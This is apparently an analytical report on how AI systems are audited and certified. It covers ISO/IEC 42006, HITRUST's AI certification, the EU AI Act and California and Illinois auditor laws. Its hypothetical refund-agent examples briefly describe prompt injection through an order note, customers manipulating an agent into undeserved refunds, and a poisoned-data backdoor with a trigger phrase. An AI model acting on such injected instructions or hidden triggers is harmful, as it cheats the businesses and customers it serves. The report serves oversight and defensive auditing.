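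The standard's main text covers competence at greater length than any other subject. It separates generic from specific technical competence, covers how staff demonstrate their knowledge and experience, and sets rules for using outside auditors and technical experts. A certifier whose own staff know little about language models could therefore bring in an outside expert.

It also has a binding annex on audit time, followed by nine pages of worked examples. The annex matters because certifiers compete for clients and a shorter audit is cheaper. An auditor with an hour to review the testing records of thirty AI systems will mostly confirm that the files exist, but with a day could trace several successful attacks through to their fixes.

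ISO/IEC 42006 adds a section on conflicts of interest to impartiality rules that were already fairly strict. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certifiers to consult on the management systems they certify. Not everyone who sells AI audits follows such rules. City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world’s first global standard* reports that hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance services and that AI developers provide many of these services. In the same article, BSI warned of "a 'wild west' of unchecked providers". BSI sells accredited certification and stands to gain if buyers avoid less scrutinised competitors, but its warning about developers who also sell assurance is reasonable.

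ISO/IEC 42006 does not appear to require certifiers to be skilled at testing AI systems. Its headings cover technical competence, but none concerns running tests or attacking a model. Accreditation bodies assess testing laboratories under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17025. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor should know enough about AI to recognise a poor red-team plan, but the certifier probably doesn't need anyone on staff who could successfully attack the refund agent.

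Some accreditations are also older than the rules in ISO/IEC 42006. Sensiba's, for example, came two months before the standard. A buyer with an older certificate could ask whether an accreditation body has since checked the certifier against the new rules.

### HITRUST's requirement to red-team

HITRUST is more specific about attacks. It launched its AI security certification in November 2024 for companies that deploy AI systems, including those that build on another company's model. A company can get the certificate only in combination with one of HITRUST's general security assessments, on the reasoning that an AI system is only as secure as the computers and networks beneath it. The certification adds as many as 44 AI requirements, depending on the type of model and how sensitive the data is. All 44 would probably apply to the refund agent, because it uses generative AI and puts confidential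 customer records into the model's prompts.

One of these requirements is that the organisation perform "security assessments (e.g., AI red teaming, penetration testing)" that consider threats specific to AI. These must take place before it deploys a new model or new or significantly modified supporting infrastructure, and at least once a year. The organisation must take whatever measures it deems necessary based on the results. Red-teaming is only an example, so a company could choose another kind of assessment, and the wording does not require outsiders to carry it out.

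The vendor also can't rely on its model supplier's results. HITRUST lets companies "inherit" some requirements by reusing a certified supplier's assessment, but not this one. That is stricter than AIUC-1's rules on cyberattacks and weapons, where the model developer's test results can be enough.

This wording is the same in HITRUST's earlier draft and its current specification. The advisory that HITRUST (2026) issued in May for version 11.8.0 of its framework mentions no change to it. The new version lets companies add a set of requirements based on the 2025 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance.

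### How the HITRUST assessor checks it

An outside assessor firm examines the evidence, and HITRUST reviews a sample of the firm's work before it issues the certificate. HITRUST publishes illustrative procedures for each requirement, arranged by levels of maturity. For the red-teaming requirement, the first three levels would work roughly like this for the refund agent:

| Level | What the assessor examines | Evidence the vendor might supply |
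|---|---|---|
| Policy | Whether a policy covers each part of the requirement | A rule that no new model goes live without a security assessment |
| Procedure | Whether procedures explain how to carry out each part | Instructions on who attacks the agent, which threats they cover and who approves the repairs |
| Implemented | A sample of security reports, plus evidence of tests before new models went live and of the measures taken afterwards | A red-team report dated before the latest model went live, with repair tickets |

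The assessor can accept an undocumented policy or procedure as far as HITRUST's scoring rules allow. At two further levels, "Measured" and "Managed", the assessor checks whether the company tracks how well its testing works and has a process for dealing with problems in that testing. None of the illustrative procedures has the assessor attack the system.

HITRUST (2024) offers a one-year certificate, ai1, and a two-year certificate, ai2, which requires the assessor to check more. The assessor scores only the "Implemented" level for ai1 but must also score policies and procedures for ai2, where two further levels are optional. The ai2 certificate stays valid for its second year only if the company passes an interim assessment, which covers a sample of the requirements and any outstanding repair plans.

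A company can pass with low scores on some requirements. HITRUST (2024) awards the certificate if the average score across all the AI requirements is at least 83 for ai1 or 62 for ai2, and the company also earns the underlying security certificate. Suppose the vendor seeks an ai1 certificate and scores 100 on 43 requirements but zero on red-teaming. Its average would be 97.7. Even with seven zeros, its average would be 84.1. A company that neglects red-teaming is unlikely to be perfect elsewhere, but a buyer who cares about attacks should ask for the score on this requirement rather than rely on the certificate.

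Assessors don't need to be attackers either. HITRUST's guidance recommends that the team as a whole understand AI technology, common threats and ways of securing AI systems. It doesn't recommend any professional certificate in AI, because the subject is so new. It suggests that a team that has never assessed an AI system consider filing a letter explaining how it made up for its inexperience, for instance through training.

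### Faults that each auditor could miss

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could miss an attack that the vendor never thought of. Suppose the vendor's red team attacks the refund agent only through the chat window and never tries hiding an instruction in an order note. The plan, results and fixes could all be in order while the agent remains vulnerable to that attack. An auditor who knows prompt injection well might notice the gap in the plan, but one who only compared the vendor's work with its plan would find nothing wrong.

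A HITRUST assessor might well catch that gap, because HITRUST also requires the vendor to keep a register of AI threats, such as prompt injection, and to review it at least every six months. The assessor could more easily miss a fault introduced between tests. Suppose the vendor red-teams the agent in January and in March gives it a tool for issuing gift cards. Adding the tool does not introduce a new model and may not involve significant changes to the infrastructure, so the vendor could wait until the following January to red-team the agent again. Its records would be complete throughout, even if customers could persuade the agent to give away gift cards. HITRUST separately requires change control for such tools, which should at least leave a record that somebody approved the change.

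HITRUST's certificate covers security but not AI safety, ethics or fairness. If the agent refuses refunds that customers are owed, the failure may fall outside the assessment. ISO/IEC 42001 is broader and could cover this failure if the vendor identified it as a risk.

### The case for auditing the process

Auditing a company's testing has some advantages over attacking one of its products. A vendor may run dozens of AI systems, and an outside test of one, such as a refund agent, reveals little about the others. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit can cover all of them, including internal tools that no customer would ask to test. The auditor can also read a year of red-team reports much faster than anyone could repeat the attacks.

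A good process also remains useful after the vendor replaces the model. Last month's attack success rate is no longer a reliable guide, but a rule that every new model must be attacked before release still applies, and an auditor who returns each year can check whether the vendor followed it. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires corrective action when a fault is found, and HITRUST requires the company to act on its results.

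These advantages depend on how good the company's own tests are. If the red team is unskilled, or managers have told it to avoid embarrassing findings, the auditor may certify testing that is well documented but weak. An auditor who counts every finding against the company would make this worse by giving the red team a reason to find less. When a report lists no successful attacks, the auditor should look more closely at how hard the team tried.

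There is little public evidence on how much these certificates reduce successful attacks on AI. HITRUST advertises that 99.62% of the environments it has certified are free of breaches, but that figure covers its certificates in general, not just the AI one. Showing that certification makes a difference would also require a comparison with similar uncertified companies, because companies that pay for certification may be more careful to begin with. Some successful attacks on AI, such as a customer talking an agent into an undeserved refund, may not count as breaches.

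### What makes an internal red-team record checkable

The auditor relies on the company's own records, so they need enough detail for a sceptical outsider to find mistakes. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (June 2026) tells auditors to start with a complete inventory of the models the company developed or modified during the audit period. Auditors should compare the inventory with training logs and deployment systems, then draw a sample and confirm that each sampled model went through adversarial testing before release. A companion volume for companies that build applications, such as the refund agent's vendor, also directs auditors to records of red-teaming or penetration testing.

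Starting with the inventory matters because a sample of test reports leaves out any model that was never tested. HITRUST's illustrative procedure starts with a sample of reports, but it then has the assessor confirm that tests came before new models went live. To confirm this properly, the assessor needs a list of the models that went live.

Sample size matters too. Suppose the vendor released 40 versions of the agent in a year and skipped the red-team test for four of them. An auditor who picks five releases at random has a 57% chance of missing all four. With 20 releases, the chance falls to about 5%.

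The record of each test should identify the exact version of the agent, including its model, instructions, tools and permissions. It should also include every attempt, successful or not. The red team should write down what counts as a success before it starts. Otherwise it could decide afterwards that a $5 refund to the wrong card was too small to matter.

The auditor also needs the full conversations and tool-call logs, not just a summary, to regrade a sample and check whether the red team graded its results correctly. If the auditor regrades 50 attacks that the team marked unsuccessful and finds no errors, the error rate among all attacks marked unsuccessful could still be as high as 7%, by the same formula that applies to attack success rates. Timestamps that the red team cannot edit help show that the tests came before the release. The auditor can also compare the number of attempts with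 the company's usage bills from its model supplier, since 5,000 attacks on an agent should produce at least 5,000 calls to the model.

Finally, an auditor should be able to trace each successful attack to a repair ticket, a software change and a retest. The Cloud Security Alliance asks auditors to verify that companies retest models after repairs, under adversarial conditions where applicable. A closed ticket shows only that someone considered the problem solved, so for the refund agent, the auditor would want to see the original attack fail against the repaired version, along with a few variations in case the engineers had blocked only the original wording.

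Even an excellent record covers only the attacks the red team tried. An auditor can compare those attacks with an outside list such as OWASP's and ask about the omissions. The auditor could also pick a few attacks from the record and watch the vendor rerun them on the live agent. Neither scheme requires this rerun, though it would take perhaps an hour and would catch a vendor whose records describe a safer agent than the one its customers use.

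## The EU AI Act: outside assessment of high-risk systems and general-purpose models

The EU AI Act lets most companies assess their own AI systems, including how well those systems resist attacks. It requires an outside assessor only for some biometric systems and for AI in certain regulated products, and that assessor starts from the company's own documents and test results. AIUC-1, ISO/IEC 42001 and HITRUST certificates are voluntary, but regulators can fine companies that breach the Act.

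The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems and for the most capable general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. High-risk systems must be resilient to attack, but the article that requires this does not mention red-teaming. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must attack them and document the results under an article that does not define a passing result.

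### High-risk systems and the postponed dates

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses under eight points, including biometrics, recruitment and the administration of justice. An AI system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside check under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I. A chat agent that issues refunds almost certainly falls into neither group, so the high-risk rules wouldn't require anyone to examine it.

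That would change if the vendor added a phone version that judged from callers' voices whether they meant to cheat the shop. The amended Act, as reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines emotion recognition to include inferring people's intentions from biometric data, which can come from physical or behavioural characteristics such as a voice. Annex III lists emotion recognition among its biometric uses.

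The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a few weeks before that date lawmakers postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Official Journal of the European Union published it in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The Omnibus did not postpone the part of the Act on assessments and certificates. The rules on certificates apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 44*, so the EU has a procedure for certifying high-risk systems more than a year before the systems have to meet any requirements.

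Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider (the company that sells a system under its own name) lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply only once the provider significantly changes the design. A vendor that launched the voice feature in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it without an assessment until it made such a change. Providers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

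### What Article 15 requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those caused by its interactions with people. It must also be resilient to attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities.

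Article 15 requires the provider to have measures, "where appropriate", against several vulnerabilities specific to AI. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training data, and in model poisoning, with pre-trained components used in training. Adversarial examples are inputs designed to make the model make a mistake, such as a recording altered so that the model classifies an angry caller as calm. The article also lists attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

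The list doesn't name prompt injection or jailbreaks. A hostile instruction in an order note is probably an input designed to make the model err. It is less clear whether a customer who talks an agent into breaking its rules is an "unauthorised third party", since the shop invites customers to use the agent. A regulator might treat this as a robustness failure, which doesn't depend on who the attacker is.

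Providers must declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but Article 15 has no similar rule for attack success rates. A shop that bought the voice feature would be told how accurate it is with ordinary callers, but would have to ask how often a determined caller can fool it.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, criticise these requirements as vague. The Act defines neither "lifecycle" nor "consistent", and it treats robustness and cybersecurity as separate properties. Machine-learning researchers often use "robustness" for resistance to both accidents and attacks, so an engineer and a lawyer could read the same test report differently. The lack of a definition for "consistent" is a problem for anyone who tests a system repeatedly. If 2% of attacks on the voice feature succeed at launch and 6% succeed a year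 later because callers have learned what works, the system hasn't changed but its resistance to real attackers has weakened.

A reasonable argument for vague wording is that a maximum attack success rate written into law would soon be out of date. EU product law usually leaves such details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows these standards is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

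The standards are late. In the recitals published in the Official Journal of the European Union in July 2026, lawmakers give the delay as one of their main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. Until the standards arrive, providers have to decide for themselves what "appropriate" means. As under ISO/IEC 42001, each can set its own limit on attack success rates, and Article 15 alone wouldn't settle whether that limit was low enough.

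The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements. If a high-risk AI system falls under that law and meets its essential cybersecurity requirements, the AI Act treats it as also meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, so the provider doesn't have to prove the same thing twice. How much an assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act reveals about attacks on the model will depend on how closely assessors examine AI-specific weaknesses.

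### Which providers need a notified body

The European Commission's *Article 43*, as amended by the Omnibus, sets out who performs the assessment. For seven of the eight points in Annex III, the provider always does the assessment itself. Recruitment software, for example, never needs an outside assessor under this article.

The Act calls this self-assessment "internal control". Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, an unofficial copy of the annex, lists three steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the requirements, and checks that its development process and later monitoring match that documentation. In ISO/IEC vocabulary, the result is a first-party declaration. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, its value depends on the quality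 of the provider's own tests, but under internal control no outsider looks at those tests before the product goes on sale.

The only Annex III systems that may need a notified body are biometric systems, which cover remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. A provider can still choose self-assessment if it fully applies harmonised standards, or common specifications where the Commission has issued them. It must use a notified body if neither exists, if it has applied only part of a standard, or if it has not applied the available specifications. It may also need one for the restricted part of a standard published with restrictions.

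The harmonised standards are late, and without any harmonised standard or common specification, every provider of a biometric system would need a notified body. Once complete standards are available, a provider that applies them in full can assess itself instead. Outside assessment therefore serves mainly as a substitute for agreed standards. This would seem backwards to someone who distrusts self-assessment because companies judge their own work, since that conflict of interest remains after a standard is published.

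For AI in regulated products, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law. The Omnibus moves machinery out of this group, leaving eleven product laws. A manufacturer can avoid an outside assessment if the product law allows this and the manufacturer has applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. The Omnibus also makes clear that adding a high-risk AI component doesn't by itself oblige the manufacturer to hire a notified body.

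| System | Who assesses resistance to attack before sale | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Chat agent that issues refunds | Nobody under the high-risk rules | Not applicable |
| Software that ranks job applicants | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Voice feature that infers callers' intentions | The provider if it fully applies the standards or specifications, otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
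| AI safety component in a medical device | Whoever the device law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission can extend notified-body assessment to the other seven points of Annex III without new legislation. It must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Recruitment software could therefore remain self-assessed if notified bodies lacked capacity, even if self-assessment worked badly.

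It is unclear how many notified bodies member states had designated under the Act by late 2026. The number is probably small, because the Omnibus also attributes the postponement to delays in setting up national authorities, which include those that designate notified bodies. Article 35, as reproduced in DATUREX's *Identification numbers and lists of notified bodies*, requires the Commission to keep a public list of the bodies and the activities for which they are designated.

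To reduce the shortage of assessors, bodies that already assess products such as medical devices can also assess the AI in them, if the authorities have checked that they meet certain requirements of the AI Act. These bodies must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028. A body that has assessed medical devices for decades may still have little experience of attacking neural networks.

A notified body's designation has a scope, much like an accreditation. DATUREX's *Recital 126* lists general conditions, including independence, competence and freedom from conflicts of interest. The Omnibus adds codes for types of AI. A body that assessed the voice feature would need the code for emotion recognition, and probably another for systems that process audio. Generative AI has its own code, and agents fall under one for emerging technologies. No code covers skill in adversarial testing, so the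 codes alone don't show whether a body has anyone who could attack the provider's system well.

### What a notified body may see and test

The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the procedure for biometric systems and gives notified bodies stronger powers than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor has. The provider applies to one body of its choice and declares that it has not lodged the same application with another, which should make it harder to seek out a lenient assessor. It submits the technical documentation and a description of its quality management system, including how it designs, develops and tests its AI.

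The body examines both. Where relevant, it also gets full access to the system's training, validation and testing data, through a remote connection if necessary. This access helps it check red-teaming results. If the vendor of the voice feature tested it with 400 altered recordings, the body could look for the same recordings in the training data. A model trained on them might resist all 400 and still fail against new ones.

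Small companies can submit their documentation in a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The notified body can still ask any provider for further evidence or tests. For example, if a vendor tested a voice feature only with clean studio recordings, the body could require more tests over a real phone line, where noise and compression may change both the attacks and the system's answers.

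If the body isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it "shall itself directly carry out adequate tests, as appropriate". This is the Act's clearest requirement for outside testing, but a provider with convincing red-team results could get a certificate without outsiders ever attacking its system. Under AIUC-1, by contrast, AIUC attacks every agent, however good the vendor's own testing was.

Annex VII doesn't specify which tests are adequate, so a strict body could run its own attacks on most systems while a lenient one could accept a well-presented report. A planned European standard, prEN 18285, may reduce this difference between bodies. VDE, a German association that also tests and certifies electrical products, describes the standard as a framework with assessment phases, checkpoints and the types of evidence required under each part of the Act.

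The body can examine the trained model and its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, only if this is necessary to assess compliance and all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. It must give reasons for its request, and EU law on trade secrets and intellectual property still applies.

These conditions protect the provider's most valuable property, but they can delay the detection of some attacks covered by Article 15. Suppose someone poisoned the training data so that the voice feature clears any caller who uses a certain phrase. The feature would behave normally in every test that omitted the phrase, and testers would be unlikely to guess it. Inspecting the training data or the model might reveal the problem, but a body that had to exhaust its other options first could spend weeks on tests that had little chance of finding it. It would help if the body explained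 early why ordinary testing can't rule out a hidden trigger.

After issuing a certificate, the body periodically audits the provider's quality management system. It can enter the premises where the provider designs, develops and tests its AI, and it "may carry out additional tests" of the certified systems. Annex VII doesn't set an interval for the audits or require the tests. The Omnibus extended this surveillance to AI in regulated products.

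### How long a certificate lasts

According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 44*, certificates are valid for up to four years for Annex III systems and up to five for AI in Annex I products, which is a long time by the standards of AI. The body that issued a certificate can suspend, restrict or withdraw it if the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider doesn't fix the problem. *Article 44 Certificates*, a copy of the text from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that the provider can have the certificate extended for further periods after a re-assessment.

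Under its quarterly schedule, AIUC would run about sixteen rounds of adversarial tests on an agent over four years. A notified body might run such tests on a biometric system once before sale and again whenever an audit gave it cause, or it might never run them. The long validity period suits lifts better than language models, although the Act has rules for systems that change during that period.

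A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The definition reproduced by Osborne Clarke covers a change made after the system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider had it assessed. Selling the voice feature to banks to screen loan applicants would change its purpose. Switching to another model could also qualify, because the new model might be easier to fool.

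If a notified body certified the system, the provider must tell that body about any intended change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. The body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. A provider that assessed its own system decides for itself whether a new model is a substantial modification and, if so, repeats its own assessment.

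Changes to a system that continues to learn after release are exempt from counting as substantial modifications if the provider described them in its documentation at the initial assessment. This is sensible for a voice analyser that gradually adapts to regional accents, since reassessing it every week would be impossible. The exemption also creates a risk, because attackers could call repeatedly to teach the system that suspicious voices are harmless. The exemption shouldn't cover that change, since the provider would not have planned for it, but the provider would first have to notice it.

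None of these rules directly addresses a new attack on an unchanged system. If callers discovered a trick in the second year of a certificate, the provider would have no modification to report. It would still have to keep the system resilient throughout its lifecycle, and the notified body could run tests at its next audit. Until then, the provider's own monitoring and red-teaming would be the main way to detect the attack. A continuous-auditing method from the European standards body ETSI is meant to narrow this gap.

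### A ban that depends on safeguards

A new ban gives companies a legal reason to run adversarial tests on their own systems well before the high-risk rules apply, even if the systems are not high-risk. From 2 December 2026, the amended Act prohibits the sale of AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a system with another purpose, such as a general image generator, if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it reliably.

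Those measures must take foreseeable misuse into account. Under the recitals, this includes attempts to get around safeguards without significant technical changes to the system, a description that fits jailbreaks. A provider can hardly know whether its safeguards are reliable without trying to defeat them, but the provision doesn't require an outsider to try. Also under the recitals, the ban on abuse material should not prevent legitimate activities such as red-teaming to check compliance with the ban. This depends on a defence in national law, so testers have to check that it covers them before they begin.

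### Article 55 and general-purpose models

The Act explicitly requires adversarial testing of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are highly capable models whose effects on matters such as public health or security could spread widely through the products built on them. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires providers to evaluate these models using standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model", to identify and mitigate systemic risks. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone it.

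The article makes the provider responsible for the testing but doesn't require it to use outsiders. OpenAI or Google could use an internal team, provided the tests reflected the state of the art and the company documented them. An outsider can assess the records later, so they need the same detail as a good internal red-team record under the certification schemes.

Article 55 sets no maximum attack success rate either. Nolte and colleagues include Article 55 in their criticism of the Act's rules on robustness and cybersecurity. Its reference to the "state of the art" does at least prevent a company from testing with the same attacks for years. But the field changes quickly, so companies can disagree about what the state of the art is, and the developers themselves have much of the expertise needed to decide.

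A developer's tests under Article 55 concern systemic risks, so the refund agent's vendor could not use them as evidence that its agent is secure.

### The Code of Practice and outside evaluators

For general-purpose models, the rules on outside assessment come mainly from the Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that the Code requires independent assessments in specified scenarios. In other cases, the Code lets a company rely on its own evaluations alone.

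The Code has less legal force than the Act. In the recitals to the Omnibus, lawmakers say that such codes have limited legal effect and that following one does not create a presumption of conformity. A developer can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, and the Commission must publish its assessment. A developer that does not sign the Code must still carry out adversarial testing under Article 55, but it has not accepted the Code's requirement for independent assessments.

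Even when a developer brings in outsiders, how much they can check depends on the terms of the assessment. An evaluator with as little time as SecureBio had with OpenAI's Astra model may be able to check only a few of the developer's results, and the developer could still truthfully report that outsiders had assessed the model.

Financial ties can also compromise evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie point out that many evaluators are small and depend financially on the companies whose models they assess. Some evaluators' staff may still hold shares in an AI company or hope to work for one later. Koivula and Tlaie compare this with Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and overlooked signs of fraud.

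They propose that the leading developers pay into a common fund, which would be used to choose and pay the evaluators. A contribution of 0.05% of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI would have come to roughly $10 million to $50 million per company at the time. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and evaluators who worked with only one developer would rotate after a set period. Evaluators would also have to meet minimum criteria, such as a record of red-teaming and good security, and formal accreditation would follow once there are standards for it.

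The main attraction of a fund is that it would break the direct link between a developer and its evaluator. It would still depend on the developers as a group, and they might all prefer evaluators who ask for little access. The proposal's own historical model, the German inspection organisation TÜV, shows that inspection can work despite this dependence. TÜV began as an association of entrepreneurs who arranged inspections of steam boilers after a fatal explosion in 1865. But boiler owners had an obvious interest in preventing explosions on their own premises, whereas much of the harm from an AI model could fall on people with no connection to its developer.

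The ordinary procedure for high-risk systems has a similar weakness, because the provider chooses its notified body. The Omnibus created a partial exception for developers that build high-risk systems on their own general-purpose models. If OpenAI sold an emotion-recognition system based on one of its models and the system needed an outside assessment, the Commission's AI Office would be responsible for the tests. The Commission would assign them to a notified body acting on its behalf, and could withdraw the work immediately if the body did it badly. OpenAI would still pay for the tests, but the body would be accountable to the Commission. The Omnibus has no such arrangement for the general-purpose model itself, even though a weakness in the model could affect every product built on it.

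## California and Illinois: laws on who may audit AI developers

California and Illinois enacted three laws on AI auditors in 2026, and none requires an auditor to test a model by attacking it. California's two laws mostly regulate the assessors, whereas the EU AI Act sets rules for AI systems and requires outside assessment of a few. SB 813 lets California recognise expert assessors, and AB 1405 regulates anyone who audits compliance with the state's AI laws. Illinois's SB 315 requires the largest AI developers to hire an auditor every year, mainly to check that they follow their own safety plans.

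| Law | Must a developer hire an auditor? | What the auditor examines | Must the auditor attack the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 (California) | No | Risks of an AI system or model, by methods the auditor proposes | No |
| AB 1405 (California) | No | Internal controls, processes and systems needed to comply with state law | No |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Yes, every year from 2028, if it is large enough | Whether the developer followed its safety plan and met its reporting duties | No |

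### SB 813: state recognition for expert assessors

SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates a category of auditor called an independent verification organisation (IVO). California's Government Operations Agency will designate an auditor as an IVO if the auditor has shown expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing methods for doing so. Designation resembles the accreditation that ANAB gives ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, except that a state agency grants it.

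The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to develop the criteria. Governor Newsom's executive order of 18 September moves their publication up to 1 May 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

To show competence, an applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has staff with enough technical expertise. The law doesn't list red-teaming as a required skill, though the agency could add it when it writes the criteria. An applicant that only reads policies might still struggle to show that it can assess a model's risks.

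The agency must consider whether the organisation manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the company it assesses. The company may pay an IVO at market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs. These must take account of false statements, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and cybersecurity lapses, which matter because an evaluator's files may contain attacks that still work.

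Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its standards and methods, and on changes to its funding or governance that affect its independence. It can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must keep the unredacted version for five years. The report doesn't have to include the results of any assessment.

The law explicitly does not require developers to hire an IVO, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a voluntary framework. A 2025 version gave developers a stronger reason to take part. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Lawmakers dropped that presumption. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows a standard identified under SB 813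 is relevant but not conclusive evidence in such a case.

A later draft would have set up a state commission. That draft called for audits against an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted law includes neither, so California will be able to recognise a good assessor without having decided what a model must withstand to pass an audit.

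### AB 1405: rules for auditors

Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the Government Operations Agency. Newsom ordered the agency to finish key work on the registry by 1 December 2027.

A covered audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). For developers of the most capable models, the relevant law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which requires large developers to publish and follow a safety plan called a frontier AI framework.

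An auditor could therefore complete a covered audit without sending the model any hostile messages. A firm that only attacks models and counts its successes probably wouldn't be conducting a covered audit, so it wouldn't have to register. The boundary is less clear if an attack is the best way to test whether a legally required safeguard works.

AB 1405 is more detailed than SB 813 about how auditors must behave:

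| Subject | What a registered auditor must do |
|---|---|
| Competence | Assign a team that together has the skills for the audit, and follow widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist |
| Independence | Refuse work if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its judgment, and never audit a system it helped to build |
| Staff | Keep people off an audit if they had a major role in its subject at the company in the previous 12 months |
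| Disclosure to the state | List its accreditations, the standards it uses and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate |
| Report to the company | Give the scope, results, supporting evidence and suggested remedies, and state what it could not assess |
| Records | Keep the report and the evidence for its results for at least 10 years |

The duty to report limitations could be especially useful. An auditor who received only a summary of the red team's attacks would have to disclose any material gap in the evidence that resulted, and a reader could then give less weight to a finding of no problems. But the report goes to the company that ordered it, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

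The rule on job offers is weaker than in earlier drafts, which barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The enacted version only bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so they can pursue one once the report is finished.

Licensed accountants can meet the independence and reporting rules by following their own profession's standards. Those standards are well established but were not written for language models. An accounting firm may be very good at checking whether a company followed a procedure but still need outside help to judge whether the procedure would detect a jailbreak.

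Registration is a weaker credential than designation as an IVO. The state does not test an auditor's skill before registering it. It publishes the information the auditor provides and can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to correct the problem. Both laws also require the state to disclaim any endorsement, so an auditor that advertised its registration number as proof of quality would mislead its customers.

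### SB 315: a compulsory annual audit in Illinois

In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require independent audits of the developers of the most capable models. The House passed the bill 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

The audit requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to "large frontier developers". To qualify, a company must have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it and its affiliates must have had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A vendor that only connects another company's model to its refund software would not qualify.

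The Illinois law covers catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons such as biological weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. An Illinois audit would therefore not cover thousands of wrongly paid refunds at the shop.

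From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects. They include how it decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, how it reduces the danger, how it uses third parties to assess both, and how it manages risks from its internal use of the model. With each new model, it must also publish a report summarising the risk assessments and the extent of third parties' involvement. A developer that involved no third parties could apparently comply by reporting that, unless it had promised in its framework to involve them.

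The annual audit starts on the same date, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance with the section of the Act that contains these duties. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours is in a different section, so the audit doesn't have to establish whether the developer met that deadline.

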